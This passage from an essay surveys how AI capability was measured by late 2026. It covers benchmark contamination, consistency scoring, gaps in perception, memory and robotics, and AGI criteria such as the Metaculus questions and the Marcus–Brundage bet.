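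They also warn that the 65% may be mostly the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. The missing third can therefore determine whether the rest is useful. In Astra's pilot experiment, the main conclusion came from a mistake in the setup, so a well-organized write-up would not have helped.

The two kinds of score can be far apart. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, the employer insists on all of them, and the model's chance of meeting each one doesn't depend on whether it meets the others.

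| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 65% to 90% adds only 12 finished tasks in a hundred, while going from 95% to 99% adds 46. Real requirements aren't independent, because one misreading of the brief will cause several failures at once, and employers forgive small faults. Both would raise the chances in the upper rows. Still, anyone who reads 65% as "two-thirds of the way to automation" is likely to overestimate how much the model can finish now and underestimate how quickly that could change.

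### Why benchmark scores can overstate usefulness

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models can saturate benchmarks without transforming the economy. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test, much as schools coach pupils for the SAT.

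Automatic grading misses whatever the program doesn't check. Code can pass every test and still be so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it.

Most benchmarks also supply context that a worker would have to find. Even the job-based tests do this to some extent. The freelancers who sold their projects to Mazeika and colleagues already knew what the finished work had needed when they wrote the briefs and chose the input files. Sun and colleagues' reviewers check that each task contains enough information before admitting it. Real clients forget to mention things or change their minds, and part of a freelancer's skill is asking the right questions before starting.

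SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, shows how contamination and faulty grading can combine. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having programmers screen the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support and advised other developers to stop reporting scores.

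OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. For example, some tests required a function to have a particular name that did not appear in the problem. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, because the problems and solutions were public.

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires a hidden name, a capable programmer who has never seen the project can't guess it, but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than better programming. Faulty tests also pushed scores down, so subtracting a fixed amount for contamination can't correct them.

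The newer tests guard against memorized answers. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to rotate them. Secrecy does not stop a developer from training on similar work, but such practice makes scores misleading only where the test differs from the job. A model that practises on thousands of tax returns and then completes real ones correctly still serves the client well. Sun and colleagues hope for this kind of improvement, because they think AI improves fastest in fields with a good benchmark.

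Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure loosely defined qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety", and researchers disagree about what those words mean. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from chance. Testing models on real work avoids some of the trouble with definitions, because people can accept a finished building plan without a theory of reasoning. But sampling is still a problem, because a good score in 23 kinds of freelance work supports a claim only about those 23 kinds.

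### When the work becomes acceptable

Low completion rates may make AI look further from economic usefulness than it is. Hong and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will cross the acceptance threshold on one task after another, and that people will then hand those tasks over. This happened with chart-making at Epoch, where full automation had no value while someone had to redo every chart, then became valuable quite suddenly when most charts came out right. The change could be smoother across a whole economy, because different tasks will cross the threshold at different times.

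The threshold is also lower for some tasks than for others. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart only "most of the time", but Epoch could still partly automate the job, presumably because a bad chart is easy to spot and replace. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for a task such as prescribing drugs.

AI work that falls short can still save time if a person can check and fix it faster than they could do the task from scratch. If a report takes four hours to write, and an employee can check an AI draft in one hour and fix it in another hour and a half, she saves an hour and a half even though the AI did not complete the task on its own.

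The Remote Labor Index can't detect this kind of gain. Mazeika and colleagues calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cheapest available mix of people and AI would cut the total cost of the projects. If AI does a $500 project acceptably for $5, the project counts as $5. If the AI's work falls slightly short, the project still counts as $500, even if the draft would have halved the freelancer's work. A score near zero therefore shows that AI couldn't replace these freelancers, though it may still have been able to help them.

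How well a model works with people matters more when they have to correct it. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, but Kan and colleagues call OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks Astra is intelligent but took a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. Kan and colleagues attribute similar complaints on Twitter to influencers whose problems are too easy to test the limits of the strongest models. Both views can be right, since a user with ordinary problems may save more time with a slightly weaker model whose work is easier to follow.

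The time an AI saves also depends on how easy its mistakes are to spot. Anyone can see that Fable's graphic is cluttered. Astra's failed pilot experiment takes much more work to correct, because a supervisor has to notice that the missing answers came from the token limit, discard the conclusion and run the experiment again. If checking the write-up takes an hour and repeating the work takes four, the job takes five hours with the AI instead of four without it, though a supervisor who trusted the write-up would have saved four hours and published a false result.

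## Which human capabilities do the best systems still lack?

The best systems may still fall short of humans mainly in lasting memory, visual perception, consistency, judgement without quick feedback, physical action and learning from little data. GPT-6 Astra made an error that a careful researcher would have avoided when it mistook its own token limit for a finding about other models. One such error doesn't show whether a system lacks an ability, has it only weakly, or has it but fails to use it every time. The difference matters to users because a second attempt may succeed if the ability is unreliable, but not if it is absent.

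### Lasting memory

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training, without the loss of earlier skills. A system could do this by continually updating its model's weights while people use it, or by writing notes that its software adds to later prompts. Today's products mostly rely on notes, because a model's weights normally stay fixed between releases.

Notes can record a fact, such as which date format a client prefers, but they are a poor way to teach a skill, such as playing the piano. They also take up room in the prompt, and the system has to recognize which of them apply.

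Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tests how well models can control a simulated humanoid using what they wrote down during practice. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene, and keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes.

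That score doesn't show how much Astra gained from practice. Measuring that would require running the same model without its files. The design also can't show the steady improvement that an employer expects from a new hire between the first week and the tenth. Every scored episode starts from the same copy of the files, so nothing Astra learns in the third scene carries over to the fourth.

Even within one task, a system can fail if it loses the record of its past actions. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes an experiment on RoboColiseum, another simulated robot test. With its full history, the system put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the history, it succeeded in only two. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are very few, but one would expect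 a system that cannot remember a failed action to repeat it.

The best systems therefore still don't learn in a way that changes the model during ordinary use. They can remember through notes, but neither robot test runs long enough to show whether this remains reliable over weeks of work.

### Visual perception

Models can describe a photograph fluently and still miscount the objects in it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of such errors. The Google group wrote 544 short questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

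Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting, at 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon put the perception share at 72% when it repeated the classification. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions have an image, but the figures still imply that questions with an image were about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as those without.

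Forty percent of the models' wrong answers were off by only one or had only one wrong element. The models repeatedly made mistakes with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

More reasoning helps surprisingly little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. This is presumably because extra reasoning still starts from the wrong facts when the model has misread a picture.

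People and models tend to get different kinds of questions wrong. Among the candidate questions, human testers were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%). The models scored 83% and 98% on those categories. The two sets of questions were not identical, so only the order of the categories is comparable, and it is reversed. Testers often made mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

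Other tests also find large weaknesses in perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 perceptual abilities, reports that eight models, given three attempts each, all failed on 16% of its 2,876 items and on 62% of its counting items. GPT-6 Astra, added after those calculations, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities. But the best score by any model was still only 45.3% for recognizing text content and 50% for visual reasoning.

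*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about everyday scenes. About 53% came from misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, and 41% from failing to infer something the picture only implied. Errors in abstract reasoning accounted for 5%. Different models tended to fail for the same reason, so the weakness probably doesn't come from one developer's choices.

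But models score higher than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) asks spatial questions about real scenes, including some in which a movement changes the answer. On questions that compare positions or distances, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that apply a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, people scored 71.3% and Astra 85.6%. When a movement changed which object was in front, people scored only 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of Astra's lead is uncertain.

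Perception is weak in places, above all in counting and in locating objects in cluttered pictures. How weak it is varies a good deal between models released in the same month. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the strict consistency measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

### Consistency

The strict measure exists because a system that is usually right can still be hard to rely on. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in 136 families of four, each containing an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. A model earns full marks for a family only if it gets all four questions right every time.

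The calculation uses the six answers to each question. If c of them are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

question score = (ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (ways to choose 4 from 6)

The family score is the product of its four question scores. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six. It has answered correctly 23 times out of 24, or 96%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the fourth question's six answers avoid the wrong one, so that question scores 5/15 and the family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

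Small differences in ordinary accuracy therefore become large differences in consistency. These are some of the results from November 2026:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Family score, all questions | Family score, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
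| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |

The top five models in the table score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 86% on the family measure. Some of the Claude models' shortfall comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Refusals inconvenience users, but they are little evidence of whether the model could have answered.

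Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model gets wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it gets right only on some attempts. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the shortfall comes from about a dozen questions that it always gets wrong. It scores 97.8% with one try and 97.9% if any one of four tries is enough, so another attempt almost never helps.

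Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability, because nearly every model solves at least one question in nearly every family. That standard is lenient, since one correct answer out of 16 meets it. Their better evidence is that failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A model that couldn't count would fail all four counting questions. These models can count but fail on particular pictures, and models from different companies often fail on the same ones. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while there were very few errors on the other three.

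It is less clear that people are more consistent. Four people tried each original question once, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and answered 90.8% of those in the final test correctly. Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to repeat questions or try the variants. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, people would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people miss some questions far more often than others, but nobody has measured it.

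In the larger set of candidate questions, people made some errors that would look absurd in a model. One question concerned a fictitious event, and three of the four testers answered it with the name of a real treaty. Another asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and again three of the four got it wrong, by missing a letter or adding one. The best models' errors may be more troublesome in practice because they recur on every attempt, so asking again doesn't expose them. Most models are still inconsistent on easy questions, but the evidence no longer shows that the best ones are less consistent than people.

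### Questions chosen because models fail them

*Humanity's First Exam* probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. Its designers started from model mistakes widely shared on social media. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They selected the variants in a similar way, with seven models.

With five models and four attempts each, a question has 20 chances to produce a failure. A question that every model gets wrong on 1% of attempts has about an 18% chance of being kept, while one they get wrong on 20% of attempts is almost certain to be kept. The finished test therefore has a much higher proportion of difficult questions than everyday use does.

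The designers also kept an original question only if at least three of four people solved it. Together with an audit that removed flawed questions, this raised the human score from 80.3% to 90.8%. Selecting for both model failure and human success can create a gap even when people and the model are equally accurate. Suppose each answers 90% of a large set of questions correctly, but they miss different ones. A designer who keeps only the questions that the model failed and the people solved will report 0% for the model and 100% for the people.

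*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, used a stricter filter. Its designers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, which is why early scores were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). As with GDPx, those scores could not measure what share of all expert questions models would fail.

Scores on such tests also tend to rise quickly, because some of the original failures were bad luck that need not recur and later models have different weak spots. Sixteen of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so comparing those models with each other is fairer than comparing them with people. Both filters favoured people, but the best models still beat the human single-try score by several points.

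### Judgement without quick feedback

Some decisions can't be checked soon after they are made. A scientist who picks a research question may not learn for a year whether it was a good choice. Astra likewise got no sign from its failed pilot experiment that its conclusion was wrong. Training by trial and error works well for mathematics and code because a program can check each answer, but Newsroom America reports that this training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

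In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported results on tasks of this kind. In one task, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers grade the designs. They graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can just clear the bar and still not be useful to a busy researcher. METR's grades are the better guide to the trend because they compare models a year apart.

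In the other task, models score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance. METR had already used a dataset of this kind to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026). The November task is probably based on the same dataset, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026). Questions such as whether utilitarianism is true have no answer key, so Cooper and colleagues judge arguments instead of conclusions. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on overall quality and on six narrower properties, including how central its target is and how successfully it attacks that target.

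One of the texts claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts rated the strength of this critique at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim enters through the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses the moral ones too. The experts gave that critique full marks for strength.

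*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for comparing a model's ratings with those of the reference expert. Unless the expert found the critique unclear, it is

loss = 0.5 × error in overall quality + 0.2 × error in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × error in correctness + 0.1 × error in clarity + 0.05 × error in each of the other two

A perfect match scores 0 and the worst mismatch scores 1. Opus 4 also rated the bad critique fully correct, but the reference expert gave it 0 for correctness. Opus 4's weighted errors on strength and correctness alone add up to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.28.

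The reference ratings come almost entirely from one person, Emery Cooper, so a model's score depends on how closely it agrees with her. Other experts don't always agree with her on the details. Four of them rated one critique of approval voting between 0.55 and 0.94 for strength. Their overall ratings were much closer, between 0.27 and 0.35, so the task is not simply a matter of taste. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well just by recognizing the style of a critique, because those written by models are mostly weak and the long ones the group wrote are almost always strong.

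This kind of judgement appears to be weak but improving. It is hard to say how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Why easy grading hides the gap

Most benchmarks would not detect poor judgement. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that their tasks tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

Suppose a program can check the answers for 60% of a researcher's work but not for the other 40%. A model that succeeds at 95% of the checkable work and 20% of the rest will score 95% on a benchmark built from the checkable work, but it can do only 65% of the job. Developers can also train models on checkable tasks, so the benchmark score may rise quickly while performance on the rest of the job hardly changes.

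METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam adds that, between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

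These comparisons don't isolate judgement, because real tasks also have vague instructions and missing background. But a model's performance on work that programs can mark is a poor predictor of how well it will do other work.

### Physical action

The tests of office work leave out physical action, but Artificial Analysis' robot test measures it with ten household and light industrial tasks. The robot is a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A language model controls the robot by writing and running code.

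GPT-6.2 Astra had the most successes, with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and walking the robot to its goal. Every other model also completed every walking episode. In the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

The failures involved household chores. Across all nine models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no robot finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that most of the models could play the full tune on the piano in most episodes. Unlike piano keys, which stay in place, a shirt changes shape whenever a hand touches it.

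How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. By August 2026, Anthropic had found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program that produces the movements. A good result may therefore be partly due to the controller.

On RoboColiseum, leading language models did better than a specialized robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at physical handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. At least in that case, the robot's hands were capable of the task, but the model did not find the right grip without help.

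Controlling real robots is harder still. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use, most of which goes to failed attempts. Playground calculates that a success rate of nine in ten would cut this to about 3 minutes and $12, purely because the model would fail less.

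On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Playground projects that the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks within a year if the recent pace continues, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher projection is based on a short period, and most of the latest gain came from two models released eight days apart.

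Speed is a separate obstacle. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models pause for a long time between commands because reasoning takes time and the internet connection adds delay. These pauses hardly matter for a chess move, but they would for catching a falling glass. Models can already perform some physical tasks dependably, but they are slow and unreliable at many more, and no model in Artificial Analysis' test could handle soft objects such as laundry.

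### Learning from little data

Data efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience. Legg pointed out that language models train on trillions of words. A person who heard or read 50,000 words every day for twenty years would take in about 365 million, and one trillion is more than 2,700 times that.

That ratio is only a rough guide. People also learn by seeing, touching and moving, which a word count leaves out, and evolution has shaped the brain they start with. A model comes out of training with some knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, far more than any one person learns. A fairer comparison would measure how much data a person and a model each need to reach the same level in the same skill.

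Robots still seem to need many more demonstrations than people do to learn a manual task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for these robots explained the usual training method. A person does the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and developers train a model on the recordings, after which the robot can do the task. The designer had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both from video once developers supplied enough demonstrations. An adult shown an unfamiliar lock needs perhaps one demonstration, though that adult has had years of practice with other locks.

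Learning quickly within a task is a different ability, and the best models are good at it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical successful player. A model can do this because its long training has taught it how to explore and test ideas, much as an adult's years of using keys help with a new lock. Models learn less well within a task when their training has prepared them poorly for it. In Artificial Analysis' test, none of the nine models learned to load a washing machine in five practice episodes.

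Models are still weak at learning from little data during training, but they already match humans at it on some short, self-contained tasks. The recent gains in robotics may illustrate Chollet's point that developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data. Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots far better than expected from their coding scores, and it suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots. If so, the models improved at those tasks through more practice, and other skills for which data is scarce may not have improved at the same rate.

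## Have current systems already reached human-level generality?

Today's systems have weak vision, limited memory and clumsy robot hands, but these weaknesses count against them only if human-level generality requires seeing, remembering and handling objects well. Criteria written years ago are useful because nobody could have chosen them to suit GPT-6 Astra's results. Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus and a bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set such criteria. All three were still open in mid-2026.

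### Four easy tests

The older Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person can do easily.

| Requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and programs and try to tell them apart | arguable |
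| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | met |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages | met |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | no known success |

In February, Ethan Mollick said every item except the Atari game had been met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

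A Winograd schema is a sentence in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" means the trophy, but if "it" is too small, it means the suitcase. WinoGrande is a large collection of such problems, and current models should pass it comfortably. Ho and colleagues' capability index implies a score of about 93% for GPT-5.

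It is harder to settle whether current systems have passed the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge who suspects a program can keep changing the subject until it makes a mistake. Whether GPT-4.5's result counts therefore depends on how skilled and determined its judges were. The Loebner contest itself last took place in 2019, so current systems can't enter it. A model also has to hide some of its abilities to pass, because answering questions on tax law, Portuguese grammar and organic chemistry within seconds would make it less convincing as a human.

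In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure. Points are rare, so a program learning by trial and error gets little feedback. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of this game and the rule that one system must pass every test. Astra's success at learning the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it might be able to play Montezuma's Revenge well enough, but nobody appears to have published an attempt by a leading language model under the question's rules. Developers have little reason to pay for one. Success would mean less than it would have in 2020, because a current model's training data presumably includes walkthroughs of the game.

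The single-system rule is less demanding than it seems, because a developer could meet it by fine-tuning one model on schemas, exam questions and the game.

### The stricter question

Metaculus's other question is about "general" AI, without the "weakly". The prediction market Manifold has a copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and it again requires one system to do four things:

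- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body
- average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, without falling below 75% in any subject
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 programming test, at the first attempt

Nobody appears to have publicly tried either of the first two. Today's systems would probably fail the Ferrari task, since they struggle with dishes and laundry.

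Leading models have averaged over 90% on MMLU for some time, but errors in the test may still keep them from meeting the MMLU requirement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. If the answer key is wrong often enough, a system that knows virology can't reach 75% unless it also reproduces the key's mistakes. Developers have moved on from APPS to newer programming tests and rarely report scores on it.

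According to Manifold, the question can also resolve without anyone running these tests, either through a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. An AI company could therefore settle it with an announcement, but the announcement would have to address these four requirements rather than AGI in general.

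| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The February figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The mid-2026 Metaculus forecasts probably predate Astra. Their uncertainty is wide, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the strict one.

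Between February and mid-2026, the date for the strict question moved forward by more than two years, while the date for the weak question had moved by only six weeks since October. This is probably because the weak question's date now depends mostly on when somebody runs an old test and somebody else rules on the result, rather than on how fast AI is improving.

### Why one item can hold everything up

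If a system must pass every test to count as having human-level generality, the date it qualifies depends only on the last test it passes. If AI passes three tests in 2020, 2023 and 2025 and the fourth in 2027, the answer stays "no" until 2027, even though the average rises from 25% in 2020 to 75% in 2025. But an average can hide a missing ability. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got 57% despite having no working long-term memory.

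The two rules also handle missing results differently. An average can leave out a test that nobody uses any more, but a question that requires every item may stay open because AI has failed one, because nobody has tried it or because its answer key is wrong. Montezuma's Revenge and virology are poor evidence that AI lacks generality, while the model Ferrari is much better evidence.

### Ten tasks and a bet

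*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet Marcus and Brundage made in December 2024, uses a rule somewhere between the two. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage had just left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both agreed that this result would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

They say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The judges won't rule until after the deadline, so the last column is based on the public evidence.

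| Task | Level | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | ordinary adult | no known trial on whole films |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | ordinary adult | plausible, no known trial |
| Write short biographies and obituaries to *New York Times* standard, with no invented facts | ordinary adult | plausible, no known trial |
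| Learn almost any new video game within hours | ordinary adult | strong for games that wait for each move |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | expert | mixed: models draft briefs, but few pass strict marking |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | expert | long programs, but no proof that they are free of bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | best people | none known |
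| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | best people | none known |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | best people | a strong candidate in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | best people | strong, but no known trial on the bet's terms |

Part of the evidence for the last two tasks is OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalized and verified the proof. The judges would still have to decide whether this counts as "paradigm-shifting", and the bet's proof task requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

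If AI had an independent 80% chance at each of the ten tasks, it would have a 68% chance of doing at least the eight that the bet requires, but only an 11% chance of doing all ten. But the tasks are not equally hard. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two from the top group. If the judges rejected both the books and the screenplays, AI would have to succeed at every other task, as in the Metaculus questions. One reader commented on the original post that the books, screenplays and discoveries demand much more than AGI, and that the terms favored Marcus.

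An untried task is less of an obstacle in this bet than on Metaculus, because Marcus and Brundage want the judges to decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges can therefore count a task as passed even if nobody has attempted it. They can also allow some tailoring, as long as the tasks aren't done by ten completely separate systems.

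Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. That forecast isn't much use now because it predates Astra by about a year and a half.

Judging the results may not be easy either. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls predicting in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, a run of AI-proved theorems seemed to have refuted the prediction, but a closer look made this less clear.

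### "Welcome to the AGI era"

None of these thresholds appeared in the announcements of September 2026. At a press briefing for Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

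When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Spyglass reports. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the remarks as a claim about how history will see the period, not as a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. That is a fair reading of the briefing, but Brockman was more direct in a separate interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

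Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o1 and then to Astra, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). NVIDIA supplies much of the computing behind such models, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*.

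AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These tests include Turing's original imitation game, the tasks from Marcus and Brundage's bet, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do. AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

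Some of the proposed tests have never been run on Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a program to create something that its designers can't explain from its design, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar problem because a stronger internal model found it, not Astra. AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems.

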